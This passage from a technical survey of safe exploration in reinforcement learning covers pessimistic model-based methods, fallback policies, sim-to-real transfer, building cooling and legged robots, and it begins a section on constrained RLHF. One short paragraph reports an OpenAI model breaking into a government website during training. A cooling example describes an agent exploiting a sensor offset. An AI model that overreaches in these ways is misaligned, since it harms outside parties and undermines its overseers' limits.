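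More formally, let $\mathcal{F}_n$ be the set of models that fit the data after $n$ episodes. A pessimistic method allows a policy $\pi$ only if

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d,$$

where $J_c(\pi, f)$ is the expected cost of the policy if $f$ describes the environment correctly, and $d$ is the cost budget. If the set contains the true environment, every allowed policy really is within budget. New data rule out some of the models, so more policies pass the test as learning goes on. An agent that knew nothing at all could never start, because for every policy there would be some model in which it was dangerous.

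### A proof for a pendulum

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) builds a learning algorithm on this idea and proves that the algorithm is safe. Its model is a Gaussian process, which predicts unknown values from nearby measurements, with a margin of error that grows with distance from those measurements. With high probability, the true result of every action lies within $\beta_n$ standard deviations of the prediction.

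In their method, a state is safe if the policy can return the system from it to a goal, such as a pendulum's upright position. They check this with a Lyapunov function $v$, which gives each state a height that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers the height, the system behaves like a ball rolling down inside a bowl and can't get out.

A computer can check only a finite grid of states, so the condition at each grid point $x$ includes a safety margin:

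$$u_n(x, \pi(x)) < v(x) - L\tau.$$

Here $u_n$ is the greatest height the next state could have, given the model's margin of error. Every state is within $\tau$ of a grid point, and $L$ limits how fast the heights can change between grid points. If a grid point has height 5.0 and $L\tau$ is 0.3, the next height must be below 4.7. A prediction of 4.2 ± 0.6 fails the test because the height could be 4.8. If more data narrow the prediction to 4.2 ± 0.4, it passes.

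The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It improves the policy and finds the largest bowl in which every grid point passes the test.
2. Among the actions that are certain to keep the system inside the bowl, it picks the one whose result is most uncertain.
3. It carries out that action and updates the model with the result.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to bring it back upright once it leans too far. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the starting policy was safe only near the upright position. After 50 measurements, the policy could recover from a wider range of positions, and the pendulum had never fallen.

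Even this small test used $\beta_n = 2$ instead of the value the proof requires, which would have made learning too slow. With this setting, the margin of error is reliable for each state separately, but not for all states at once.

The grid is a more serious limitation. With 100 points per variable, the angle and speed of a pendulum require 10,000 grid points, and each additional variable multiplies that number by 100.

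### From a few variables to camera images

LAMBDA, a 2022 method, applied pessimism to agents that see only images. It learns an ensemble of world models, each of which turns the images into a compact description and predicts how that description will change. The agent trains in these models, and a Lagrangian method adjusts its policy using the highest cost any of them predicts.

This did not keep LAMBDA safe during training. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) introduced a method called CERL and compared it with LAMBDA and CPO on three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles. LAMBDA and CPO both took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to get within the usual budget of 25, while CERL stayed within it for all 5 million steps.

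CERL also uses the worst prediction of an ensemble, but it replaces the Lagrangian penalty with a logarithmic barrier. In effect, it maximises

$$J_r(\pi) + \eta \log\big(d - J_c^{\text{worst}}(\pi)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier. With $\eta = 1$, reducing the unused budget from 10 to 1 lowers the score by 2.3, and reducing it from 1 to 0.1 lowers it by another 2.3. The loss grows without limit as the cost approaches the budget. CERL also takes smaller learning steps near the limit, as C-TRPO does.

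CERL's final rewards were similar to LAMBDA's, though slightly lower in one task. The reported costs are medians over five runs, each based on averages of 10 episodes, so individual episodes may well have gone over budget. The CERL paper acknowledges that the conditions for a formal guarantee are practically impossible to meet.

A pessimistic agent can also get stuck with a mediocre policy. Suppose the safety budget is 15 and the model predicts that a promising policy will have a safety cost of 8, plus or minus 10. The worst case is 18, so the agent cannot use the policy. If the agent learns enough from safer policies to reduce the margin to 4, the worst case falls to 12 and the policy becomes available. An agent that pursues only reward may never collect the data needed to reduce the margin.

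*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides training into two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the reward and explores where the model is least certain, using only policies that pass the pessimistic test. In the second, it pursues the reward. For Gaussian-process models, the paper proves that the agent stays within budget in every episode with high probability. It also proves that after a finite number of episodes the agent finds a policy close to the best it can safely reach.

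The Gaussian-process version incurred no cost while exploring a simulated pendulum and cartpole, a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. A version that relied on the average prediction and an exploration method with no safety limit both incurred costs, but they earned more reward afterwards, so pessimism reduced performance.

For image inputs, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks, which can't predict danger before they have been trained. The agent therefore starts with 200,000 steps in which it isn't required to be safe. This is less than 5% of the training data, but it is still 200 Safety Gym episodes, and somebody would have to supervise all of them if the agent were a real robot.

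After this period, ActSafe violated the constraint far less than LAMBDA and CPO, which had the same head start, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. A version of SafeDreamer, which also learns a world model from images, generally had higher costs and lower rewards than ActSafe and LAMBDA. This is limited evidence about SafeDreamer, because ActSafe's developers ran the test and some of them had also developed LAMBDA.

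As and colleagues also tested the exploration stage in tasks where rewards are rare. In three Safety Gym tasks of this kind, ActSafe far outperformed a version that pursued only reward, and it violated the constraint just once. In a cartpole task, an agent that began with random and unsafe actions still learned too poor a model to do well, so unsafe exploration did not give it better data.

### How SOOPER switches between two policies

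Wendl and colleagues combined pessimism with a fallback policy in SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). The designers supply a cautious policy that is already safe but does the task poorly. The agent learns a better policy, and the cautious one takes over whenever the episode might exceed its safety budget. SOOPER combines two of the 2016 approaches, practice in a simulator and oversight by a trusted policy, but the agent learns its own simulator.

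Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast. The learning policy may act only if

$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

The first term is the cost the agent has already incurred in this episode. The second is the forecast, which assumes that the agent takes the proposed action $a_t$ and then follows the fallback policy $\hat\pi$:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \big(c(s_k, a_k) + \lambda\, \|\sigma_n(s_k, a_k)\|\big)\Big].$$

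Here $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty, which SOOPER measures by how much the networks in its ensemble disagree. The weight $\lambda$ converts this uncertainty into extra cost. An action passes the check only if the fallback policy could take over immediately afterwards and still be expected to finish within budget.

For example, suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 10 and $\lambda$ is 6, and ignore the discount factor. The robot has incurred a cost of 4 when its learning policy proposes an unfamiliar shortcut. The model predicts a further cost of 2, and its uncertainty along the way adds up to 0.8. The total is

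$$4 + 2 + 6 \times 0.8 = 10.8,$$

which is over budget, so the fallback policy takes the usual route. In another episode, the robot reaches the same place with a cost of only 1. The total is now 7.8, and the robot may try the shortcut. The data it collects there reduce the uncertainty to 0.2. From then on, the robot can take the shortcut even after incurring a cost of 4, because the total is only 7.2.

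The learning policy trains mainly in the world model, where mistakes do no harm. When the real agent would have to hand over to the fallback policy, the imagined episode ends and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have earned from that point. If this estimate is 5 and the agent could safely earn 8 by acting differently, it learns to avoid the handover. SAILR also ends episodes when its backup policy takes over, but it applies a penalty that its designers have to choose.

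SOOPER adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so it doesn't need a separate exploration stage like ActSafe's. This let Wendl and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the total reward the agent loses during training compared with the best safe policy. Apart from a factor that reflects how hard the environment is to learn, regret grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes. If that factor stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would raise the limit tenfold, so the average loss per episode would shrink.

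### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the environment differed from the one where the starting policy was trained, for example in the length of a pole or the strength of the motors. They compared it with SAILR and two methods that don't guarantee safety during learning. All four started from the same policy.

SOOPER was the only method that stayed within budget throughout training in all five tasks. In each task, it also earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within budget. These results held when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. They generally measured costs as averages over 128 episodes, so the results provide strong evidence about average cost but little about the worst episodes.

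They also tested SOOPER with images, on a cartpole task in which the cart must not move too far to either side. The agent saw three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values in total. It stayed within budget and came close to the best possible performance. However, its world model used the output of a separate network that had learned to interpret the images before the test, in a slightly different version of the task. The only hazard was also much easier to recognise than the varied hazards in HASARD or those in the household scenes used for SafeVLA.

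In another experiment, the starting policy came from 2 million recorded steps of a Safety Gym task in which a point robot has to reach goals. The agent again stayed within budget and outperformed the other methods. But somebody would first have to record those 2 million steps, the equivalent of 2,000 episodes, and the result doesn't include any harm done while recording them.

The most demanding test used a fast remote-controlled car, with 60 control steps a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them or leaving a marked area. The cost of a collision increased with the car's kinetic energy. The car started with a policy from a simulator and continued learning on the real track. Over five runs, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the starting policy, and the average cost stayed within budget throughout.

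In a second version of the test, the agent started from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving instead of a simulator. It also improved while staying within budget.

The car improved its own model as it drove, whereas the air hockey robot described earlier relied on an accurate model of its arm that engineers had supplied. Still, the tyres didn't move, and a motion-capture system tracked the car, so the car didn't have to recognise obstacles with a camera.

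### What the starting policy contributes

A simple emergency brake would also be a safe fallback policy. Wendl and colleagues tried one in a version of the point robot's task with a smaller goal, which was harder to find. Braking kept the robot within budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback policy that could already reach larger goals. Agents that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes, whichever fallback policy they used. The starting policy therefore helped the agent find the goal as well as avoid danger.

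The starting policy did not have to be especially good. In a harder version of the task with more obstacles, SOOPER reached the best performance from each of three starting policies with different levels of caution.

The agent also needed the fallback policy less often as training went on. When Wendl and colleagues removed the rule that ends an imagined episode at the handover, the agent had no reason to avoid handovers, and its costs stayed high. Some of the safety layers and recovery policies described earlier had the same weakness.

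### Requiring safety in every sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the same race car to test SBSRL, a method without a fallback policy. SBSRL samples several possible models and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget in each, instead of adding a penalty for uncertainty. It also requires each episode to provide a minimum amount of new information. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the agent doesn't need to explore further.

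In simulated pendulum and cartpole tasks with Gaussian-process models, SBSRL stayed within its limits in every episode, while a version that used only the average prediction did not. On the real car, SBSRL started with models trained on 25,000 steps of driving under a safe but mediocre policy, then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It earned more reward than the initial policy and kept the average cost within budget. The version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

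The car's state consists of seven numbers, but because the controls and measurements are delayed, the latest reading alone is not enough. Adding recent readings and commands brought the input to 45 numbers, which is large for a Gaussian process but far smaller than an image.

The budget of 15 deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres. The SOOPER and SBSRL experiments also came from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, so independent groups have yet to confirm the results on other machines.

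### Where the proofs stop applying

Vignola and colleagues state plainly that their neural-network version "does not inherit the GP theorems", meaning the proofs for Gaussian processes. Their formula for the number of sampled models shows how large the gap can be. To be safe with high probability, at least one sample must be close to the true environment. This requires

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\big(1 - e^{-m(B^2/2 + \phi)}\big)}$$

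samples, where $m$ is the number of state variables and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. $B$ limits how far the true environment can differ from the initial model, and $\phi$ increases as the required match gets closer.

For example, with $B = 2$, $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a system with two state variables needs about 66,000 samples, and one with seven, like the car, needs about $5 \times 10^{15}$. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process experiments and five neural networks for the car. These numbers worked well in the tests, but the proof doesn't explain why.

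SOOPER has a similar gap. Its proof requires the uncertainty weight to be

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\, \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, \frac{(1 + \sqrt{m})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{C}$ is at least the highest possible cost of a step and $\sigma$ is the amount of random noise in the environment. With $\bar{C} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, seven state variables, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the weight is about 7,200. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at a single step would then add about 7 to the forecast, and the agent would hardly ever get to use its own policy. In practice, the designers choose a smaller weight. Wendl and colleagues found that higher weights made cartpole stay within budget more consistently, while lower ones led to higher rewards.

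Both proofs also assume that the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that the true environment always lies within the model's margin of error. An ensemble can violate this assumption without warning. If all five networks have learned the same mistake, their predictions will agree, and the agent will treat a dangerous action as well understood. Wendl and colleagues report that the uncertainty estimates were reliable in their experiments, but nobody can check them in advance for every situation the agent might meet.

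### How smooth the world has to be

Safe exploration also requires a way to infer what will happen in states the agent has not visited. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves that a safe region can't grow beyond what the initial model allows unless data from inside the region can be used to infer something about the outside. Most methods make this inference possible by assuming a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the result can change when the state or action changes slightly.

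Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, plan the route of a simulated Mars rover by assuming that the gradient changes by at most 0.08 from one cell of terrain to the next. The rover knows where each move will take it, but not which cells are too steep. Any slope of more than 29 degrees, a gradient of about 0.55, is unsafe. If the rover's measurements show that a cell's gradient is at most 0.40, the next cell's can be at most 0.48, so that cell is safe. A cell two steps away could have a gradient of 0.56, so the rover must take more measurements before entering it. The rover also enters a cell only if it has a safe way back.

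CoLSafe-MDP caused no violations on an artificial 20 by 20 grid or on a 40 by 40 grid of real Martian terrain. On the terrain grid, it finished exploring in 0.8 seconds, while an earlier Gaussian-process method took 10.7 seconds and entered one unsafe cell. A Gaussian process's computation time grows with the cube of the amount of data, so doubling the data makes it take about eight times as long. CoLSafe-MDP avoids this by updating only the cells near each new measurement.

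Choosing the smoothness limit is difficult. If it is too low, the world can change faster than the agent assumes, and the guarantee fails. If it is too high, the agent may learn almost nothing. Yang and colleagues showed this with their method, SEE, on a simple simulated system with a position and a speed. The true limit was 1.73. With limits of 1.73 and 1.90, SEE eventually explored the entire region in which the system could stay safe. With a limit of 2.00, 16% above the true value, it explored about 1% of that region.

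The amount of initial knowledge mattered just as much. When the model was exactly right in a small area around the starting point, SEE explored the whole safe region. Without that initial accuracy, it explored 0.04%. On a pendulum, it covered about half of the safe region. SEE never violated a constraint in these tests. However, it has to check every combination of state and action, and the largest system tested had only three state variables.

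SOOPER's proof assumes that the cost is smooth, meaning that it changes gradually, but this can be false in larger environments. A car one millimetre from a tyre has no collision cost, while one that hits the tyre at full speed has a large cost. Safety Gym's costs also jump from 0 to 1. The proof as stated would not cover these tests, even with a perfectly calibrated model.

### A safe average can include a crash

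SOOPER and SBSRL limit only the expected cost of an episode. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10, has incurred no cost so far, and is considering an action with a 5% chance of causing a crash with a cost of 100. The expected cost is 5, so SOOPER allows the action if the model is accurate and predicts no other costs. If the crash happens, the fallback policy takes over only afterward, for the rest of the episode.

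SEE and CoLSafe-MDP instead apply their limits at every step, which is much closer to the 2016 problem. The table compares these four methods from 2026.

| Method | Environments tested | Limit applies to | Main knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEE | Two or three state variables on a grid | Every step | A rough model and a smoothness limit |
| CoLSafe-MDP | Grids of 400 and 1,600 cells | Every step | The result of every move, safe starting cells and a smoothness limit |
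| SBSRL | Simulated robots, a real car with 45 input values | Average cost | Enough data or prior knowledge to find a safe first policy |
| SOOPER | Simulated robots, 64 by 64 images, a real car | Average cost | A safe starting policy |

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both name stricter limits on individual states as a goal for future work. A designer could come closer to such a limit by setting a very small budget, such as the 0.01 unsafe steps per episode mentioned earlier. But SOOPER's forecast also includes the penalty for uncertainty, so even slight disagreement between the networks would use up the whole budget. The agent would then have to follow its fallback policy almost all the time and would learn very little.

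## Real machines: simulators, hand-written limits and human resets

Engineers who use reinforcement learning on physical equipment rarely leave safety to the learning algorithm. They train the policy in a simulator, write strict limits on what it may do, or keep a person nearby to reset the machine. With these precautions, agents have cut the energy that buildings use for cooling, and four-legged robots have learned new ways of walking with few or no falls. But these systems explored very little. One agent made small random adjustments in a data centre for three hours, another tried about 14 experimental actions a day in a building, and the robots practised each new skill for less than an hour.

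### Training in a simulator first

A simulated robot can crash thousands of times without breaking anything, and it gains experience much faster than a real one. *A Walk in the Park* (2022), a paper about robots that learn to walk, estimates that a suitable simulator can provide about four and a half months of experience in one day. If the policy stops learning before it is transferred to the real robot, that robot never has to explore.

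The danger then lies in the differences between the simulator and reality. Engineers usually deal with them by domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many simulators that differ in properties such as friction, mass and motor strength. The policy has to stay within its cost budget on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c(\pi, \xi)\big] \le d,$$

where $\xi$ stands for the properties of one simulator.

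Averaging a policy's cost over several simulators can hide a dangerous case. Suppose the budget is 10 and a policy for a car has costs of 2, 4 and 21 in three simulators. The average is 9, so the policy passes, but if the real floor is as slippery as the one in the third simulator, the real cost will be more than twice the budget. All the simulators may also be wrong in the same way. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proved that domain randomisation can produce an unsafe policy however small the difference between the simulators and the real machine.

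Their method, SPiDR, makes the policy avoid situations in which the simulators disagree. At each step of training, several simulators predict the next state, and the program adds their disagreement to the cost:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_j \text{Var}\big(s_{1,j}, \dots, s_{n,j}\big).$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the $i$-th simulator's prediction for the $j$-th state variable, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For example, three simulators might predict that a slow car will stop after 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres, and that a fast one will stop after 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 metres. The variances are about 0.007 and 0.24, so with $\lambda = 10$ the penalty is about 0.07 for the slow car and 2.4 for the fast one. SOOPER penalises uncertainty similarly, but compares neural networks that learn from the real machine.

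Yarden As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and it incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs might collide and make the robot fall. The team ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1.

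Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines. SPiDR's policies stayed within budget on both. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because its slower driving kept the car from overshooting the goal. The Go1 completed every SPiDR trial without falling. With RAMU, an earlier method designed to cope with differences between simulation and reality, it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The main reason, As and colleagues think, is that RAMU trained in a single simulator.

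Simpler precautions did not keep the car within its safety limit. When As and colleagues set the limit to zero in simulation, the real car exceeded its own limit by less, but still exceeded it. In a separate simulated test, they made the car's throttle response vary four times as much across the training simulators, and the resulting policies still broke the constraint.

As and colleagues call the transfer "zero-shot", meaning that the policy needs no data from the real machine. This is true of the first policy they deploy, provided $\lambda$ is large enough. They then lower $\lambda$ step by step, testing on the real machine each time, until the real cost is close to the budget. Engineers therefore still do some trial and error, but with a handful of finished policies, starting from the most cautious.

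SPiDR's proof also requires the real machine to be reasonably close to the simulators. Agreement among the simulators can be misleading, as it can with SOOPER's networks. If every simulator leaves out the same hazard, such as a patch of oil, the penalty will be close to zero, and a policy that has stopped learning cannot adapt to such a hazard. As and colleagues suggest combining simulation with safe learning on the machine, as the SOOPER race car did.

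### Random adjustments in a data centre

Google had no simulator for one of its large data centres, so its researchers let a program experiment on the building. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program learned to cool a server floor that had dozens of cooling units, each with a fan and a water valve. The program had to keep air temperature and pressure close to their targets, because overheating can damage the servers.

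For three hours, the program moved every fan and valve at random. Every 30 seconds, it changed each control $u$ according to the rule

$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{\min},\; \min(u_{\max},\; u_t + v)\big),$$

where $v$ is a random number between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. If a fan runs at 60% of full speed, for instance, its permitted range is 40% to 80% and $\Delta$ is 5, its next speed will be between 55% and 65%. The engineers took the range from records of normal operation. They limited the size of each change because sudden changes can wear out the equipment.

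This is a form of bounded exploration, one of the approaches from 2016, but the limits apply to the fans and valves, not to the temperature. They work only if every combination of settings they allow keeps the servers cool enough throughout the experiment.

After 360 such steps, the program had a linear model of how the controls affected the server floor, which it used to plan ahead and choose new settings every 30 seconds. Lazic and colleagues call this model-based reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a primary source shows that the system was more than a predictive controller.

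Lazic and colleagues also tested whether the random exploration was necessary. They built a second model from a week of ordinary records, which gave it 56 times as much data as the first. They built a third from three hours in which the program always chose the settings that were best according to its current model. Under comparable conditions, the controllers' average costs for power and water, in arbitrary units, were 110 with random exploration, 118 with the records and 140 without deliberate exploration. The ordinary controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about what would happen if the settings changed.

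Lazic and colleagues estimated that their approach could cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) credits them with 17.9%, but that figure matches the improvement in the program's objective, which only approximates the dollar cost. Temperatures and pressures stayed near their targets most of the time, though Lazic and colleagues don't report how often either exceeded a safe limit. Each controller ran for only about a day, which is too short to test it under rare conditions.

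### Eighty-three limits in two commercial buildings

Commercial buildings are harder to cool than data centres because the demand changes as people come and go. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) reports two live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, one on a university campus and the other in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The agent, BCOOLER, read 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, every five minutes.

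The engineers gave it 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. At each step, BCOOLER did the following:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed all the limits on actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy each combination would use and the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor would reach in the next 15 minutes.
3. It discarded every combination that might break a sensor limit. For an upper limit $w$, a combination survived only if $\mu + \sigma \le w$, where $\mu$ is the average prediction and $\sigma$ is the disagreement between the networks.
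4. On 95% of steps, it chose the surviving combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. On the other 5%, it explored by favouring promising combinations with uncertain results.

For example, if the water must not be warmer than 45°F (about 7°C), a prediction of 44.2 ± 0.5°F passes and one of 44.2 ± 1.0°F fails. Exploratory actions had to pass the same test, so BCOOLER never deliberately tried anything it expected to be unsafe. It explored on about 14 of the 288 steps in a full day.

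BCOOLER could guarantee that its actions stayed within their limits, since it chose them itself. It could only predict the sensor readings, and it broke the limits on those about as often as the conventional controller did. Some of these limits were too tight for either controller to keep. Luo and colleagues accepted a small number of violations, which is reasonable when a violation means slightly warm water for a few minutes.

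BCOOLER used a simple rule rather than its neural networks to decide how many chillers to run. Each chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. BCOOLER gave control back to the conventional controller if it broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Engineers could also switch BCOOLER off at any time. After any of these events, only a person could switch it on again.

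BCOOLER and the conventional controller alternated daily for three months. Allowing for differences in weather and demand, BCOOLER used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the complex. The conventional controllers had been tuned beforehand, so the savings in an average building might be larger. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the evidence is two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

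As in the data centre, records of normal operation were a poor substitute for exploration. The conventional controller nearly always made the same choices, so the networks learned to predict energy use without using the settings. Luo and colleagues eventually trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's operation, even though they had about ten times as much data from the conventional controller.

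Writing the limits was difficult. The building managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to put every rule into mathematical form. Some of the limits contradicted one another and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others ruled out actions that the conventional controller took routinely. The engineers kept finding such mistakes during the experiments and corrected them with Trane's help.

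A limit is also only as reliable as the sensor it depends on. In one case, the main supply sensor had to read no more than 45°F, but a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main one. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and brought the main sensor to exactly the 45°F limit. If the main sensor had been the inaccurate one, the same behaviour could have made the water too warm while every reading looked acceptable.

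### Robots that can afford to fall

The main danger for a legged robot during learning is falling over. A person can stand by to reset the robot by picking it up, but this does nothing to prevent damage from the fall. In *Trial without Error*, the human overseer instead blocked catastrophic actions before they happened.

Human resets are acceptable with small, cheap robots. *RealAnt* (2020) describes a low-cost four-legged robot that learned three tasks from 60 episodes, or 10 minutes, of experience. A person could move it back into position between episodes, mainly to keep the tracking system accurate.

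Relying on a person to reset the robot slows longer training, because a robot may need hundreds or thousands of attempts. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), a four-legged robot learned several walking directions in the same training process, which let it stay inside the training area. The system also automated the resets and the balance between reward and safety, and the automatic balancing made the robot fall far less often.

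*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) reports the number of falls. As in Recovery RL, a separate safe policy took over when the learning policy was about to put the robot in an unsafe state.

| Skill | Time spent learning on the robot | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard gait |
| Walking with the legs close together | 29 minutes | 0 | Left and right legs 41% closer than normal |
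| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | Up to four jumps before losing balance, compared with two |

Nobody had to reset the robot by hand during the first two tasks. Learning on the robot can also add to what simulation provides, as the policy trained in simulation had managed only two jumps. But the robot already had a working gait and a policy that could keep it upright, and an agent that starts with neither has to discover what makes it fall.

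*Grow Your Limits* (2023) addressed this with a learned model of the robot's movements. The program restricted the robot's actions where the model's predictions were wrong, so the robot didn't have to fall to learn that unfamiliar movements were risky. It fell less and used less force than with unrestricted exploration. However, the paper's main goal was faster learning, and it offers no formal guarantee of safety.

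More recent work has also tried to make falls less harmful. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Unitree G1 humanoid learned in simulation to brace itself with its limbs in a triangular shape. When a researcher pushed the real robot over as it walked in place, it protected its most important parts in much the same way. *Robot Crash Course* (2025), which trained a policy to fall softly, describes falling as a risk that legged robots cannot avoid. Less damaging falls allow a robot more trial and error, but they don't protect a person or a fragile object in its path.

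### Constrained methods on industrial planning problems

BCOOLER's engineers built their own system because they found no standard algorithm would work without major changes. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested standard constrained methods on other industrial decisions, such as scheduling a chemical plant or running power stations. The problems are simulated, and many combine continuous choices, such as how much to produce, with yes-or-no choices, such as whether to start a machine.

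Eight algorithms, including CPO, P3O and several Lagrangian methods, were trained with a cost budget of 25. A solution counted as reasonable if its cost was below 25 and its reward was within 35% of the best possible. The table shows the lowest final cost any of the eight achieved in each main case.

| Problem | Lowest final cost | Did any method find a reasonable solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Restocking a supply chain | 0 | Yes |
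| Maintaining compressors | 19.9 | Yes |
| Maintaining compressors that fail at random | 7.9 | Yes |
| Switching power generators on and off | 0 | Yes |
| Running a power grid with batteries | 0.02 | Yes |
| Blending materials to meet quality standards | 180 | No |
| Scheduling a chemical plant | 71 | No |
| Scheduling the plant's individual machines | 71 | No |

In the three unsolved problems, a small change in an action can start a different sequence of tasks or use up a material that the plant needs later. Reward and cost can then change suddenly, which makes it hard for the algorithms to improve a policy through small adjustments. Some of the cost in the two scheduling problems doesn't represent harm, because the environment corrects many impossible instructions before carrying them out and adds to the cost when it does so.

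Ramanujam and colleagues used a conventional optimisation program as a standard for comparison, since it can exactly solve the problems that have no randomness while keeping every constraint. In the generator problem, the constrained method FOCOPS caused no violations, and its operating costs were about 12% above the minimum. P3O also caused no violations, but its costs were 2.8 times the minimum.

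These figures describe finished policies. In the generator problem, several of the more stable methods took about 100 rounds of training to bring violations down to a low level. Each round contained 100 episodes, and each episode represented one day, so the agents needed

$$100 \times 100 = 10{,}000 \text{ days},$$

or about 27 years of simulated operation. No power company could let an agent learn this way on its own generators.

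### Has engineering made safe exploration unnecessary?

These projects may suggest that safe exploration matters less than it seemed to in 2016. SPiDR's robots did not learn on the real machine. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites energy savings of 14% to 21% in a working data centre from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records instead of its own experiments. If simulators and records keep improving, engineers may rarely need an agent that explores on a real machine.

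The cooling experiments are evidence against this, because in both a small amount of exploratory data was more useful than a large amount of data from normal operation. The air hockey robot that used ATACOM also lost most of its skill when it moved from simulation to a real table, and it regained much of that skill only after long training there. Engineers have reduced the amount of exploration, but some of the best results still depended on it.

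The other reading is that reinforcement learning has been used only where engineers already know every danger. This is largely true, since most of these projects had few and familiar dangers, which hand-coded responses handle well. For example, the data centre's designers knew which fan speeds were normal, and the Go1's designers knew how far its joints could turn.

But the engineers did not foresee every danger. BCOOLER's limits contained mistakes that nobody noticed until it was running, and two-legged balancing still led to falls. The projects had in common an environment where unexpected mistakes did little damage or could be corrected in time, because a building warms up slowly, a small robot can survive a fall, and somebody was there to step in.

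This limits how far their success applies to the 2016 problem. On a power grid, one of the 2016 examples, a serious fault can spread before an operator has time to react, so a switch that returns control to the old system would protect the grid much less than it protected BCOOLER's buildings.

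## Language models and agents that use software

Companies now also train language models by reinforcement learning, and these models choose among far more possible actions than any robot in the tests above. Researchers have tested constraints on language models, mostly to make the finished model less harmful. One 2026 method kept every policy it ran during training within a limit on average harm, but it adjusted only eight numbers in the model.

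An agent that operates software can cause harm during training, which a model that only writes text rarely does. In June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website during the company's internal training and evaluation. OpenAI has since cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training.

### A cost model for harmful text

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and the whole response is an episode. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

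$$100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$$

possible responses of 100 tokens. Nobody could list the safe ones in advance, as the shield for the water tank does with its valve settings.

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score works poorly when the most helpful answer is also harmful, such as clear instructions for making a poison. *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a learned reward model for helpfulness and a separate learned cost model for harm.

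The cost model learns from two kinds of human judgement: which of two responses is more harmful, and whether each response is safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the formula. If $y_1$ is the more harmful response and $y_2$ the less harmful one, the cost model $c$ trains to minimise

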